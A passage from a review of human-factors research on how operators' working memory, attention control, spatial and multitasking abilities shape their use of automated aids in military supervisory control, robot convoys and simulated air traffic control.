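Reading the table forwards predicts performance from the operator and the conditions. The network can also run in the opposite direction, from performance to whatever is unknown. Suppose half of all candidates have high working memory, and one candidate of unknown memory meets the standard under high load with poor messages. Bayes' rule gives the probability that this person has high working memory:

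(0.5 × 0.60) ÷ (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.75

If the candidate had met the standard under low load with good messages, the probability would have risen only from 50% to 51%. Almost everyone passes such an easy trial, so a pass is weak evidence about a candidate's memory.

The same rule can be used to infer unknown task conditions. Suppose an operator with low working memory met the standard during a shift for which nobody recorded the load or message quality, and that the four combinations of load and messages are equally common. There is a 38% probability that the shift combined low load with good messages, and an 8% probability that it combined high load with poor ones. Ahmed and colleagues see inference about unobserved task conditions or memory capacities as the particular strength of Bayesian networks.

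A manager choosing operators should be careful with these backward probabilities, because they depend on how common each type of person is. If only 10% of candidates had high working memory, the 75% would fall to 25%. Most of the people who met the standard would then have low working memory, although each person with high working memory would still be three times as likely to meet it. To choose operators or working conditions, the manager should set the required chance of meeting the standard and look in the table for combinations that reach it. If the required chance is 80%, operators with high working memory qualify in every condition except high load with poor messages, while those with low working memory qualify only under low load with good messages. Under high load with poor messages, better messages would be enough to bring the first group up to the requirement, but the second group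 would also need a lower load.

If 80 trials are spread evenly over these eight cells, each probability is estimated from only 10 trials. Six successes out of 10 are compatible with a true success rate from about 31% to 83%, so a small difference between neighbouring cells would mean little. Dividing people into high and low memory groups also treats someone just above the cutoff as identical to the best scorer.

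In a second 2014 paper, *A Look At Probabilistic Gaussian Process, Bayes Net, And Classifier Models*, Ahmed, De Visser and colleagues proposed using such models in formal verification, in which engineers check whether a system meets its specification. A model of the operator would let engineers include the human in that check, using probabilities to describe the operator's behaviour even where the machine's might be certain. The paper presents this as the start of a discussion. The reliability of the check would still depend on how well the laboratory data described the people who later operated the system.

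### When two people share the work

Control rooms often have more than one operator, and it isn't obvious how to describe a team's ability. A pair with memory spans of 8 and 4 has the same average as a pair with spans of 6 and 6, but it includes both the strongest and the weakest of the four operators. The best predictor of the result should be the weaker member's score if the job fails whenever one person fails, the stronger member's score if one person can take over everything difficult, and the average if both contributions add up.

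McKendrick, Shaw and colleagues (2014), in *Team performance in networked supervisory control of unmanned air vehicles*, tested two-person teams on the air defence task at two levels of task load and three levels of aid reliability. Each member took verbal and spatial tests of working memory. The average of the two members' spatial scores predicted team performance better than the other measures of team memory. This fits a job in which both people contribute and much of what they must remember is where things are.

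If a team's performance depends only on its members' average span and rises linearly with it, how a manager pairs people doesn't change total performance. Four operators with spans of 8, 8, 4 and 4 could form one team averaging 8 and one averaging 4, or two teams averaging 6, and the total would be the same. Mixed pairs would still be better if every team has to reach a minimum standard.

Such a comparison rests on less data than the number of participants suggests, because each team produces only one result. Sixty people make 30 teams, and a correlation from 30 cases is very imprecise. By contrast, *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation* reports a later experiment with 101 university students. With that many independent results, a correlation of 0.43 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.58, which would often still be too wide to establish that one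 memory test predicts better than another, particularly when the two tests overlap.

The effect of task load also depended on the automation on every measure of performance, and teams with a reliable aid declined less when the load rose. This result describes the average team, so it doesn't show whether a reliable aid narrows the gap between teams with large and small working memories.

The two members communicated by text, so the researchers could also compare their messages with their performance. Teams did better when they exchanged more messages about enemy locations and more that built rapport, and worse when they used more words overall. McKendrick and colleagues conclude that communication of task-relevant information could help in selecting operators and teams. The case for selecting on memory is stronger, though, because the course of a mission can affect how a team communicates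 but not its members' memory capacity. A team that is coping has time for friendly remarks, and one in trouble may need many words to sort out the problem. An experiment that trained some teams to write shorter messages about locations could show whether the habit itself helps.

### Who makes good use of adaptive automation

Adaptive automation gives more or less help as circumstances change, unlike the aid discussed so far, which behaved the same way regardless of how the operator was doing. In an earlier experiment that the lab describes, people supervised air and ground vehicles while also planning routes, answering messages and watching for changes on the display. Target-recognition software switched on only when a person's detection of changes fell below a threshold. This improved change detection and situation awareness and reduced workload compared with automation that didn't adapt.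 Because the system responded to each person's performance, it needed no ability test in advance.

The benefit of adaptive help still depends on how the operator uses it. In *Individual performance markers and working memory predict supervisory control proficiency*, Saqer and Parasuraman (2014) tested operators under low and high task load with no, low or high automation. The aids engaged targets on their own and sent text reports. Each person's baseline performance predicted both their later performance and how they used the automation. The more skilled operators showed more disuse, meaning they neglected automation that could help.

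Disuse of an automated aid is sometimes the right choice. For example, an operator might be able to deal with up to 12 targets in a scenario and stop 90% of them, while an aid stops 80% of the targets left to it. When 10 targets arrive, the operator alone would stop 9 and the aid alone would stop 8. When 20 arrive, the operator alone would stop about 11, but the two together would stop about 17 if the aid took the 8 that the operator couldn't deal with. The operator is therefore right to ignore the aid until more than 12 targets arrive. A baseline test can identify people who are good at the task, but some of them may need training in when to hand targets to the aid.

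Working memory span did not predict overall performance in this experiment, contrary to earlier findings, as Saqer and Parasuraman note. But people with higher spans coordinated better with the automation when its level didn't suit the task load, for example when it was highly automated and there was little to do, or the reverse. In a mismatch, the operator has to work out how to divide the targets, which a well-matched system would make easier. If the finding holds, adapting automation well to the task load would reduce the need to select operators for working memory.

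Any link between working memory and the use of automation in this experiment needs to be replicated before it is relied on. The experiment had six combinations of load and automation, so relating two memory tests to the use of automation in each one produces 12 correlations. Even if memory had no effect, there would be a 46% chance that at least one correlation was significant at the 5% level, assuming they were independent. Brady and colleagues list a paper by Saqer and Parasuraman, which they date to 2017, among the studies in which working memory predicted performance. If they mean this experiment, the entry is wrong, because working memory did not predict overall performance.

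Saqer's later work found almost the reverse pattern. In the first study of the doctoral dissertation *Mitigating Effects of Working Memory Constraints on Automation Use through Interface Redesign* (Saqer, 2015), participants took tests of working memory capacity, simple memory span and controlled attention before a similar air defence task. Their scores correlated with performance on the main task but did not predict use of the automation. The results may differ partly because the experiments measured different aspects of automation use. People can use automation often but at the wrong moments, so the amount of use is a poor measure of appropriate use. That doesn't explain why memory predicted performance in only one of the experiments.

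The dissertation also reports the unexpected result that short-term memory predicted performance on the main task. Simple span tests of short-term memory ask people to remember items without doing anything else in between, so they depend more on storage than operation span does. The result fits poorly with the argument by Lee and Engle (2026), in *Beyond Working Memory Capacity*, that much of the predictive power of working memory tests may come from attention control, including the ability to keep a goal in mind and resist interference. The difference matters to designers because a display that keeps enemy positions in view should help if operators mainly run out of storage, but could make matters worse, by adding one more thing to look at, if they mainly lose track of their goal when interrupted.

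In Saqer's eye-tracking data, people who directed a larger share of their fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) at the message window used the automation more. No other measure correlated with use. Looking at the messages may have prompted people to use the automation, but they may equally have looked because they had decided to rely on it. When Saqer added a chime and a flicker to draw attention to the window, people used the automation less.

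## Targeting advice that is right or wrong: working memory and attention control

Saqer's experiments left it unclear whether working memory tests predict performance because they measure storage or control of attention. Researchers at Clemson University and the US Military Academy at West Point have studied the question with a simpler task. Each trial takes a few seconds and comes with advice that is either right or wrong, so the researchers can score people's performance separately for each kind.

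### The task

The operator looks at a grid with three friendly units, three enemy units, a headquarters and three units that serve only as distractors. The operator has to find which of the nine possible pairs of friendly and enemy units is closest together. If two pairs are equally close, the operator picks the one whose friendly unit is nearer to headquarters. Meanwhile, a panel shows radio call signs that change every five seconds, and the operator has to click a button whenever "Hunter-6" appears.

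The aid is a table of distances next to the grid. In *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency*, a master's thesis at Clemson, Leidheiser (2016) compared two versions. Information automation listed all nine pairs in order of the enemy unit's number, so the operator had to search for the shortest distance. Decision automation listed only the three closest pairs, with the shortest distance at the top. Both tables were right in 16 of every 20 trials (80% reliability) and gave wrong distances in the other four. The grid stayed in view, so operators could check the table against it.

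Undergraduates had 10 seconds for each trial and adults aged 65 to 75 had 20, limits Leidheiser set after pilot tests with each group. The time pressure was lower than one might expect, since students took 5.3 seconds on average and older adults 10.2, about half the time available. But before analysing the results, Leidheiser removed the trials in which people ran out of time, where the limit mattered most. If people with small working memories ran out of time more often, the results understate how much they struggled.

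### When more automation helps and when it hurts

*Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust* (Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin, 2017) used the same simulation with young adults. A higher degree of automation improved performance when the aid was correct and worsened it when the aid was wrong, consistent with the lumberjack effect. The pattern was strongest among people with lower working memory, who also trusted the automation more. Leidheiser, who cited the work before it was published, adds that people depended on the aid more as task load rose, especially those with lower working memory.

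Hypothetical figures illustrate how this could affect the ability gap. Each cell gives the percentage of correct choices with information automation, then with decision automation.

| Trials | Lower working memory | Higher working memory | Ability gap |
|--|--|--|--|
| Advice is right | 65 → 80 | 75 → 83 | 10 → 3 |
| Advice is wrong | 40 → 15 | 50 → 45 | 10 → 30 |
| All trials, at 80% reliability | 60 → 67 | 70 → 75.4 | 10 → 8.4 |

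The overall effect of moving to the higher degree of automation is

net change = reliability × gain when right − (1 − reliability) × loss when wrong

In this example, if the advice is right 80% of the time, decision automation raises overall accuracy above that of information automation by 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 25, or 7 percentage points, for people with lower working memory, and by 5.4 points for people with higher working memory. An experimenter who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that decision automation slightly narrows the gap between the two groups, although the gap triples when the advice is wrong. The overall figure is misleading if wrong choices after bad advice are the ones that lead to deaths. If the advice were right less than 62.5% of the time, the people with lower working memory would do better with information automation.

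The Clemson researchers set out to test the explanation that catching a mistake takes the same memory that the aid was meant to spare. With decision automation, an operator can read the top row and remember almost nothing. To check that row, the operator has to estimate a distance on the grid, remember it while estimating the next one, and keep track of which pairs remain, all while watching for Hunter-6. *The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults' Performance* (Textor, 2020) describes a failure as suddenly returning the memory demand that the automation had removed. People with small working memories therefore benefit most from an accurate table and have the most difficulty checking an inaccurate one.

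Leidheiser suggests that memory also matters from one trial to the next. People have to remember the aid's past mistakes to suspect it of another. Those who forget will overestimate its reliability, which could explain why people with lower working memory trusted it more. In *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) regard it as an open question whether the effects found with older kinds of automation carry over to generative AI.

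### Older adults and the limits of the memory explanation

Working memory declines with age, so older adults should have particular trouble with wrong advice. Leidheiser analysed results from 40 students (average age 18) and 42 older adults (average age 70). On operation span, the students averaged 38 points out of 75 and the older adults 23, a difference of about one standard deviation. The table shows how often each group chose the right pair. Guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

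| Aid | Students | Older adults |
|--|--|--|
| Information automation, right | 63% | 62% |
| Information automation, wrong | 40% | 39% |
| Decision automation, right | 80% | 73% |
| Decision automation, wrong | 44% | 44% |

The two groups coped equally well with wrong advice, despite the large difference in working memory. The higher degree of automation did not make wrong advice more harmful either. People did slightly better with decision automation when the table was wrong, but the difference was not significant.

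The older adults may have kept up because they had more time. With information automation they took almost 11 seconds on an average trial, longer than the students were allowed. Under the students' limit, many of them would have had to answer sooner or not at all, and their smaller working memories might have hurt their performance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that age or memory is unimportant when time is short.

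Within the older group, working memory predicted accuracy, accounting for 18% of the variance with information automation and 11% with decision automation. Among students, it didn't predict accuracy with either aid. For older adults, each extra point on the span test went with about 0.4 percentage points more accuracy with either aid, so memory made about the same practical difference in both conditions. These slopes don't support Leidheiser's view that the difference between 18% and 11% confirms that information automation demands more memory from older adults.

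Leidheiser also gave each person a score for complacency, which means monitoring and checking automation too little. The score combined comparisons of accuracy and time taken between trials with right and wrong advice. After allowing for age, working memory accounted for only 1.3% of the variance in complacency with decision automation, which was not significant. With 82 people, the result is compatible with a correlation between about −0.11 and 0.32. The memory explanation predicts a clearly negative correlation, because people with less memory should be more complacent, but this range includes only weak negative ones.

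However, skill can look like complacency on the complacency score, because people who are good at using a correct table can have a larger drop in performance when the table is wrong. Pak, McLaughlin and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of individual differences in working memory in older adults*, found a pattern that would have this effect. Older adults with higher working memory outperformed those with lower working memory when the automation was correct, but all of them did poorly when it was incorrect. Leidheiser co-wrote the article, and its design closely resembles the older-adult half of the thesis, so the two may describe the same people and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

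Rovira and colleagues found nearly the opposite in young adults, for whom low working memory was a particular handicap when the advice was wrong. Leidheiser blames the low task load in the thesis, where the number of units on the grid never changed. With so few units, people could manage the task without the table.

Textor's thesis casts doubt on this. To see whether older adults would have more trouble on a harder test, Textor replaced the military scenario with taxi dispatching, added a still higher degree of automation and varied the workload. Performance fell by a similar amount in younger and older adults when the automation failed. But it fell only under low workload, whereas Leidheiser's explanation implies that the drop should have been clearest under high workload.

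Some students were evidently much better than others at catching the automation's mistakes, but operation span explained little of the difference. When decision automation was wrong, the students' accuracy averaged 44%, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. Each student saw at most 16 wrong tables of this kind, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of no more than about 12 points. The weak results for working memory therefore can't be due to people all responding to bad advice in the same way.

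### The case for attention control

Pak and McLaughlin later changed their minds about which ability to study. With the psychologist Randall Engle, they argued in *The Relevance of Attention Control, Not Working Memory, in Human Factors* (2023) that working memory tests measure storage and controlled attention together, so a correlation with such a test is hard to interpret. In operation span, for example, a person can forget the letters because there are too many to store or because the sums distract from rehearsing them. They recommend new three-minute tests of attention control, which they report predict complex performance better than working memory tests do.

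Lee and Engle distinguish two functions of attention control: maintenance, which keeps a goal active despite distraction, and disengagement, which lets go of information that has turned out to be misleading. In the targeting task, maintenance would help an operator keep looking for the closest pair instead of clicking the top row out of habit, and disengagement would help the operator abandon that row once the grid contradicts it. Neither function requires the operator to remember many distances.

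Two kinds of evidence support this view. People with high working memory scores tend to do well on tests such as antisaccade, which require almost no memory. Span tests that interrupt people with sums predict reasoning and other complex performance better than tests in which they only repeat a list. Saqer's result for short-term memory is still an exception.

Other psychologists are less convinced. The review *Working Memory and Attention* (2019) finds mixed evidence for a close relationship between the two. Many studies have found that working memory correlates with attention control, a few have not, and the correlations have other possible explanations. Some theories hold that working memory is limited by storage, by the ability to bind items to their context or by the search for items in long-term memory. Lee and Engle reply that these processes often depend on attention control themselves.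 They may be right, but if every rival process counts as a use of attention control, it is hard to say what evidence would count against their theory.

### A direct comparison

Textor (2023), in *The Role of Attention Control in Automation Performance*, a doctoral dissertation at Clemson, brought the argument back to automation with two studies. In Study 1, people with higher attention control made more accurate decisions than others when they had information automation, but not when they had decision automation. The higher degree of automation had disproportionately helped people with lower attention control. (The abstract attributes the difference in accuracy to "working memory". This is probably a slip, because the aim of Study 1 was to test attention control and the abstract goes on to explain the result by attention control.)

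Decision automation thus appears to have narrowed the ability gap, but that would not make it safe for people with low attention control. They could gain overall and still do much worse on the minority of trials in which the advice is wrong, as in the imaginary table above.

Study 2 used hierarchical regression to compare the two abilities, predicting accuracy first from working memory alone and then from working memory and attention control together. Adding attention control significantly improved the prediction in most conditions, so it provided information about performance that working memory scores did not.

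It is tempting to infer that attention control is the real cause, but a better test can produce the same result. Suppose a single ability correlates 0.50 with accuracy and two tests both measure it, a noisy one with a reliability of 0.5 and a precise one with a reliability of 0.8. The expected results are:

| Tests in the equation | Variance in accuracy explained |
|--|--|
| Noisy test alone | 12.5% |
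| Precise test alone | 20.0% |
| Both tests | 20.8% |

Adding the precise test to the noisy one improves the prediction by 8.3 percentage points, while adding the noisy test to the precise one improves it by 0.8. This makes the precise test seem to measure a more important ability, although both tests measure the same one. In Robison and colleagues' data, operation span and antisaccade were about equally reliable, so neither would have had this advantage. But Lee and Engle recommend newer attention tests because they are more reliable. Researchers need several tests each of working memory and attention control to separate the two abilities.

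Rovira and colleagues found more trust among people with lower working memory. Ku (2024), in *The Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory on Trust Recovery*, found more trust among people with higher attention control, at least before the automation had failed. If tests of working memory and attention control both mainly measured attention control, the two results should agree. The timing may explain why they don't. An aid that has never failed deserves trust, and an attentive person might be quicker to notice both its good record and any later decline.

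*Paying Attention to Trust*, an exploratory study, also linked attention control to people's general propensity to trust automation. But attitudes do not reliably predict behaviour. In Leidheiser's study, older adults scored higher than students on a questionnaire about readiness to depend on automation, but were no more complacent during the task.

### Noticing failures on several displays

In the targeting task, the operator always knows where the advice is and only has to judge it. A person who supervises several automated displays also has to look at the right one at the right time, which seems to depend more on attention than on holding information in memory. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people each monitor three displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, under both low and high workload,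 and tracked their eyes.

People overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, so if they overlooked 20% of false alarms, they would overlook about 50% of misses. A false alarm draws the operator's eye to the display that is wrong, whereas the operator has to find a miss without any signal. People also caught fewer failures under high workload, and the 85 participants in *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* reacted more slowly to a failure that followed another.

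People divided their attention about equally among the three displays, and a display's reliability made little difference to how well they caught its failures. Dividing attention equally is a poor way to find mistakes, because over 100 events on each display, the least reliable one would make 30 errors and the most reliable one 5. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people start by trusting or distrusting the system as a whole. To learn which display to watch, people would have to keep track of each one's failures separately, so memory may matter here too.

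These results describe the average participant and don't show which ability makes someone a good monitor. *Paying Attention to Trust* cites a 2019 paper by Foroughi and colleagues as early evidence that attention control is linked to performance with automation. But the abstract of the three-display experiment reports no result for attention control, so it should not count in favour of either explanation.

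### Which explanation is stronger

Attention control has somewhat better support than working memory, mainly because Textor's Study 2 compared them directly and found that attention control added to the prediction in most conditions. The findings on working memory are also inconsistent. People with low working memory scores had the most trouble with wrong advice in Rovira and colleagues' experiment, but working memory made no difference to how older adults handled wrong advice, and it did not predict complacency in Leidheiser's thesis. If limited working memory capacity were the main obstacle to checking advice, its effect should have appeared more consistently.

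However, the lead is small and rests largely on a single dissertation, and a difference in test quality could have produced it. Most of these experiments also come from one group of collaborators, who reused the same task. Fluid intelligence overlaps with both abilities and could be the reason each predicts performance. An employer choosing operators today would do better to try tests of both abilities than to replace one with the other.

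A stronger experiment would vary the demands of the task as well as measure the people. Lee and Engle recommend varying memory load and interference separately, which would be easy to do with the targeting grid. Adding friendly and enemy units would give operators more distances to remember. Adding call signs that resemble Hunter-6 would distract them without adding distances. If storage limits how well people check advice, the gap between high and low scorers on memory tests should widen mainly when there are more units. If attention control is the limit, the gap on attention tests should widen mainly when there is more distraction.

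## A robot convoy and an air traffic sector: handling several tasks at once

In the targeting experiments, operators made one main decision at a time and watched for a call sign as a secondary task. Robot operators and air traffic controllers often have several important duties, and automation usually takes over only some of them. Operators could use the time and attention this frees to do their remaining work better, or they could relax. The US Army Research Laboratory and a group at the University of Western Australia each studied this in simulations and measured their operators' abilities.

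### Chasing a truck with four robots

The Army laboratory developed RoboLeader, a software agent that coordinates a team of ground robots so that the operator can deal with the agent instead of with each robot. *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and Qu, 2011) summarises an early experiment in which operators searched for targets with four or eight robots. Operators with RoboLeader finished their missions about 13% sooner than those without it, but the number of targets found did not differ significantly. If both groups found the same number, the RoboLeader group found about 15% more per minute (1 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 1.15). Finishing sooner is useful when the robots are needed for another mission, but it doesn't protect soldiers from targets that the operator missed.

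Different abilities also went with different measures. People with higher spatial ability found more targets, while people with better attention control reported lower workload.

For the next experiment, the laboratory added a moving target, a slow truck that a drone tracked from above. The 28 participants, 25 men and 3 women from the Orlando area with an average age of 21, used four ground robots to chase the truck until at least two robots had cornered it. They also had to look for other targets in the video from all four robots.

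To plan such a chase, RoboLeader identifies the junctions where robots could intercept the truck and calculates a path from each robot to each junction, which makes 16 paths for four robots and four junctions. It assigns the robot with the shortest path first, then the next closest, until every robot has a destination, and repeats the calculation as the truck moves.

This method is fast but can produce poor assignments. Suppose robot A is one minute from the north junction and two from the east, while robot B is two minutes from the north and ten from the east. Assigning the shortest path first sends A north and leaves B with a ten-minute drive east. Sending A east and B north would block both junctions within two minutes. An operator who can picture the routes might notice the better assignment, so spatial ability could still matter when software does the planning.

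Participants worked under four conditions: planning the chase by hand, with partial help, with partial help plus a display that rated their plan, and with RoboLeader in full control. They caught the truck 63% of the time by hand and 89% with RoboLeader's assistance. RoboLeader in full control did better than people planning by hand or with partial help. Participants also reported lower workload with RoboLeader.

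The extra display made little difference. It rated whether each robot was heading the right way, using

direction score = 100 × cos(angle between the robot's heading and the straight line to the truck)

The display gave a robot 100 for driving straight at the truck, 50 for heading 60 degrees off and −100 for driving directly away. It also rated how well the robots' plans covered the truck's escape routes. The display didn't help, possibly because operators could see from a low score that their plan was poor but not how to improve it.

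Participants who often played video games caught the truck more often than those who seldom played, and had better situation awareness. Both groups were small, with only 28 people in total, but Lin also found that gamers performed better and felt less distress when supervising several drones. Men and women in Lin's study differed in performance and stress, but the differences were no longer significant once Lin allowed for gaming experience. Researchers who recruit mostly young men may therefore learn little about operators who don't play games.

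Lin's abstract also conflicts with Brady and colleagues' account of the dissertation. They report that conscientious participants did worse under high workload, whereas the abstract links conscientiousness to higher engagement and better performance when demands were higher. The dissertation has several performance measures, which may explain part of the conflict, but until it is resolved, conscientiousness is not a sound basis for choosing drone operators.

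### Unreliable advice and the neglected side tasks

The truck experiment varied how much RoboLeader did but did not show how operators would cope if its advice were often wrong. *Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Chen and Barnes, 2012) addresses imperfect automation and individual differences. *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny) describes a simulation in which an operator manages four ground robots and RoboLeader changes the robots' plans as the mission develops. These publications share a subject, an agent and most of their authors, so they are best counted as one line of evidence.

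In a conference paper from this work, *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011) report that attention control affected how well people handled the tasks as a whole, especially the secondary tasks of communicating and monitoring gauges. This makes sense if people prioritize the task they consider most important. An operator who has to check a doubtful route will look at the gauges less often, and someone who is slow to shift attention will return to them later.

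Scoring only the main task could therefore hide most of an ability gap. Imagine that operators with high attention control make 80% of route decisions correctly and answer 90% of messages, while those with low attention control get 78% of routes right and answer 65% of messages. The gap is 2 points on routes and 25 on messages. An employer who looked only at routes would see no reason to test attention control, even though a missed message could contain a warning.

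### The convoy

The convoy experiment gives the most detailed evidence on how ability changes the benefit of RoboLeader. Operators supervised a convoy of manned and unmanned vehicles travelling through a simulated environment. They managed its route with RoboLeader's help, looked for targets around the vehicles and kept track of the situation. Each participant worked with three levels of assistance.

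Wright, Chen and colleagues first reported the experiment in full in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (2013). *Human-automation interaction for multiple robot control* (Wright, Chen and Barnes, 2018) appears to describe the same experiment. On average, more assistance improved performance and reduced workload, but the effect depended on the operator.

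| Operators | Effect of more assistance |
|--|--|
| Lower spatial ability | Performance improved up to the highest level |
| Higher spatial ability | Performance declined at the highest level |
| High self-rated attention control | Performance improved |
| Low self-rated attention control | No benefit |

RoboLeader also raised the situation awareness of people with lower spatial ability to nearly that of people with higher spatial ability. A route planner reduces the need to picture roads and positions, so it would plausibly help this group most.

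The performance gap also narrowed for a less welcome reason. The figures below for the percentage of targets spotted are invented, but they follow the reported pattern.

| Assistance | Lower spatial ability | Higher spatial ability | Ability gap |
|--|--|--|--|
| Lowest | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Middle | 60 | 76 | 16 |
| Highest | 66 | 68 | 2 |

Moving from the middle level to the highest nearly closes the gap, but more than half of the change comes from the stronger operators getting worse. The average falls from 68% to 67%. Based on these figures, an organisation whose operators all had high spatial ability should use the middle level, and one whose operators all had low spatial ability should use the highest.

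For attention control, by contrast, assistance widened the gap. People who rated their own attention highly gained from more assistance, and the others did not. One explanation is that the attention the agent frees helps only people who can redirect it. Wright and colleagues cite earlier research in which people responded particularly slowly when they switched from looking for targets to managing the spacing of a convoy. Operators still have to switch between tasks when an agent does some of the route work.

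These findings leave it unclear how much assistance to give an operator who is weak in both abilities. The spatial result suggests giving more, while the attention result suggests that more would not help. Such operators are probably common, given how strongly the two abilities correlated in Robison and colleagues' data. Comparing high and low scorers on one ability at a time can't show which effect is stronger in someone who is weak in both.

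It is also unclear whether the attention scores measured attention, since they came from the 20-item questionnaire discussed earlier. In the truck experiment, Chen and colleagues defended the questionnaire by citing an internal reliability of 0.88, which means that people answer its statements consistently. Someone who wrongly believes they have poor attention would also answer consistently, so the figure doesn't show that the questionnaire measures attention.

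The spatial result is better supported because it comes from a performance test. Participants took two spatial tests, cube comparison and orientation. The report's breakdowns of target detection and situation awareness by spatial ability use the orientation test, which more closely resembles the task of relating a map to the view from a vehicle. The finding shouldn't be extended to people who score well on cube comparison but poorly on orientation.

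### Relief or disengagement

At the highest level of assistance, participants showed what Wright and colleagues call potentially complacent behaviour, a sign that they had disengaged from the task. Workload ratings can't reveal this disengagement, because an operator who uses the time saved to search for targets may rate workload as low as one who has stopped searching.

Disengagement might explain why operators with high spatial ability got worse. They may have found the convoy easy enough at the middle level and paid less attention once the agent did even more. This guess could be tested by adding a demanding search task at the highest level. If these operators were just bored, their performance on the convoy should recover.

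*Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2018) similarly argues, from work on attention control, that higher levels of automation don't necessarily reduce workload or improve performance, because each level makes its own demands and operators differ in how well they meet them. One person may find it tiring to work out a route by hand, while another finds it harder to stay alert and check the agent's route.

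The convoy researchers also tracked eye movements, which revealed individual differences that the workload ratings did not show. For example, they compared the number of fixations and pupil size in people with high and low attention ratings. The comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on how people use a rating scale.

The more detailed eye-tracking results need to be read with caution. The 2013 report divides the screen into areas and relates how participants looked at each one to attention ratings, the two spatial tests and gaming experience. Relating two eye measures in eight areas to four characteristics at three levels of assistance would produce 192 correlations, and about 10 of them would be significant by chance. A pattern across several areas is therefore more credible than a single striking correlation.

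### A score for multitasking

The Western Australian group thought earlier experiments could not explain why ability mattered, because the automation in them didn't take over work that relied on the ability being tested. To avoid this problem, Greenwell-Barnden, Bender and colleagues measured multitasking ability and provided automation meant to reduce the need for multitasking (*One size fits one*, 2019).

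They first had people do several laboratory tasks and extracted what the scores had in common. The reasoning is that each score contains three parts:

task score = shared ability + skill at that particular task + noise

Skill at one task and noise make scores differ from task to task, whereas the shared part pushes them all in the same direction. Suppose the shared part accounts for 30% of the variance in each score. In a plain average of several such scores, its share is

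0.3 × number of tasks ÷ (1 + 0.3 × (number of tasks − 1))

This gives 56% with three tasks and 72% with six. Factor analysis refines this by giving more weight to the tasks that best reflect the shared part.

The method finds a common ability but can't show what it is. People who reason well tend to do well on most tests, so the common ability may include fluid intelligence as well as skill at combining tasks.

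A laboratory score may also matter less once people have experience of the job. *Military experience predicts military multitasking better than laboratory measures in officer cadets* supports this. Someone who has practised a combination of tasks may no longer need to divide attention between them as a newcomer does.

### Accepting aircraft, handing them off and finding conflicts

The group then had people control a simulated sector of airspace. The controller accepts aircraft that enter, hands off aircraft that leave and looks for conflicts. Accepting and handing off are routine, but they keep interrupting the search for conflicts. The researchers related the multitasking score to results from a manual condition for some participants and from an automated condition for others.

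How much automation helped operators accept and hand off aircraft depended on their multitasking ability. That ability also predicted conflict detection and situation awareness, but automation improved neither, and the researchers found no sign that automation's effect on them varied with ability.

Greenwell-Barnden and colleagues suggest that capable operators may not need the automation, which fits a pattern in which poor multitaskers gain more from it. Suppose poor multitaskers take 12 seconds to accept an aircraft by hand and good ones take 7, and that both take 5 with automation. The first group saves 7 seconds and the second saves 2. Part of this difference could arise because there is a limit to how fast anyone can respond. If moving the mouse and clicking takes at least 4 seconds, good multitaskers could save at most 3. The automation would still be more useful to poor multitaskers,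 but their larger saving wouldn't show that it had replaced an ability they lacked.

The absence of an interaction for conflicts and awareness is weak evidence that automation affects everyone alike. Suppose 100 people are split evenly between two conditions, each with equal numbers of good and poor multitaskers, and their scores have a standard deviation of 10. The average benefit of automation would have a margin of error of about 4 points. The difference in benefit between good and poor multitaskers would have a margin of about 8, because it compares four groups of 25 instead of two groups of 50. An experiment of that size could easily miss a difference of 5 points.

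In a doctoral thesis, *Less is More*, Greenwell-Barnden (2023) proposes profiling people's multitasking ability to predict their performance and workload with automation that assists the same ability. The title limits the claim to low-degree automation. If the approach works, an employer could reserve the aid for the controllers who need it. The others would keep handling aircraft themselves and would presumably stay in practice in case the aid fails.

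*How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (March 2026) examines automation that makes mistakes, which is a harder test of the idea. If the 2019 pattern carries over, poor multitaskers should gain most when the automation is right. They could also lose most when it is wrong, because they would have to notice the error while doing everything else. The 2019 comparison of manual and automated control can't show whether this happens, so it isn't safe to assume that an aid that helps poor multitaskers with routine handoffs also suits them when it may fail.

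### Better output without better understanding

Surprisingly, automation did not improve situation awareness in the air traffic task. Black (2019), in *There's an app for that*, cites research suggesting that awareness depends on multitasking and that most failures of awareness are failures of multitasking. If so, reducing the need to multitask should raise awareness.

The automation may have had two effects that cancelled out. A controller who accepts an aircraft by hand has to look at it, and may notice its altitude and direction. Automating this step frees some attention but also removes a reason to look. Alternatively, controllers may not have used the time they saved to study the traffic. Eye tracking could help separate these explanations by showing whether controllers looked less at newly accepted aircraft, and where they looked instead.

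The type of question matters as well. One example from the study asked which of four aircraft was at the same flight level as SQ48. Someone can answer it from the altitudes alone, without understanding which aircraft are likely to cause trouble, so it mainly tests perception. Guessing also raises scores on such questions. If people know the answer or else guess evenly among four options,

share who know = (share correct − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

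A score of 70% would then mean that about 60% knew the answer. Questions about what a controller should do next might have produced a different result.

In the convoy, by contrast, operators with lower spatial ability did gain awareness when the agent planned routes. Without its help, they may have spent so much effort on the map that they missed what was around the vehicles. The air traffic controllers may have had no comparable obstacle that automating acceptances and handoffs could remove. The two results also came from different abilities and different questions, so they don't show that route planning is generally better for awareness than automating routine steps.

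RoboLeader reduced workload in both the truck chase and the convoy, but in Lin's drone simulation the level of automation changed how much people relied on the machine without changing their workload. Designers therefore can't assume that operators who rely heavily on an aid find the job easier.

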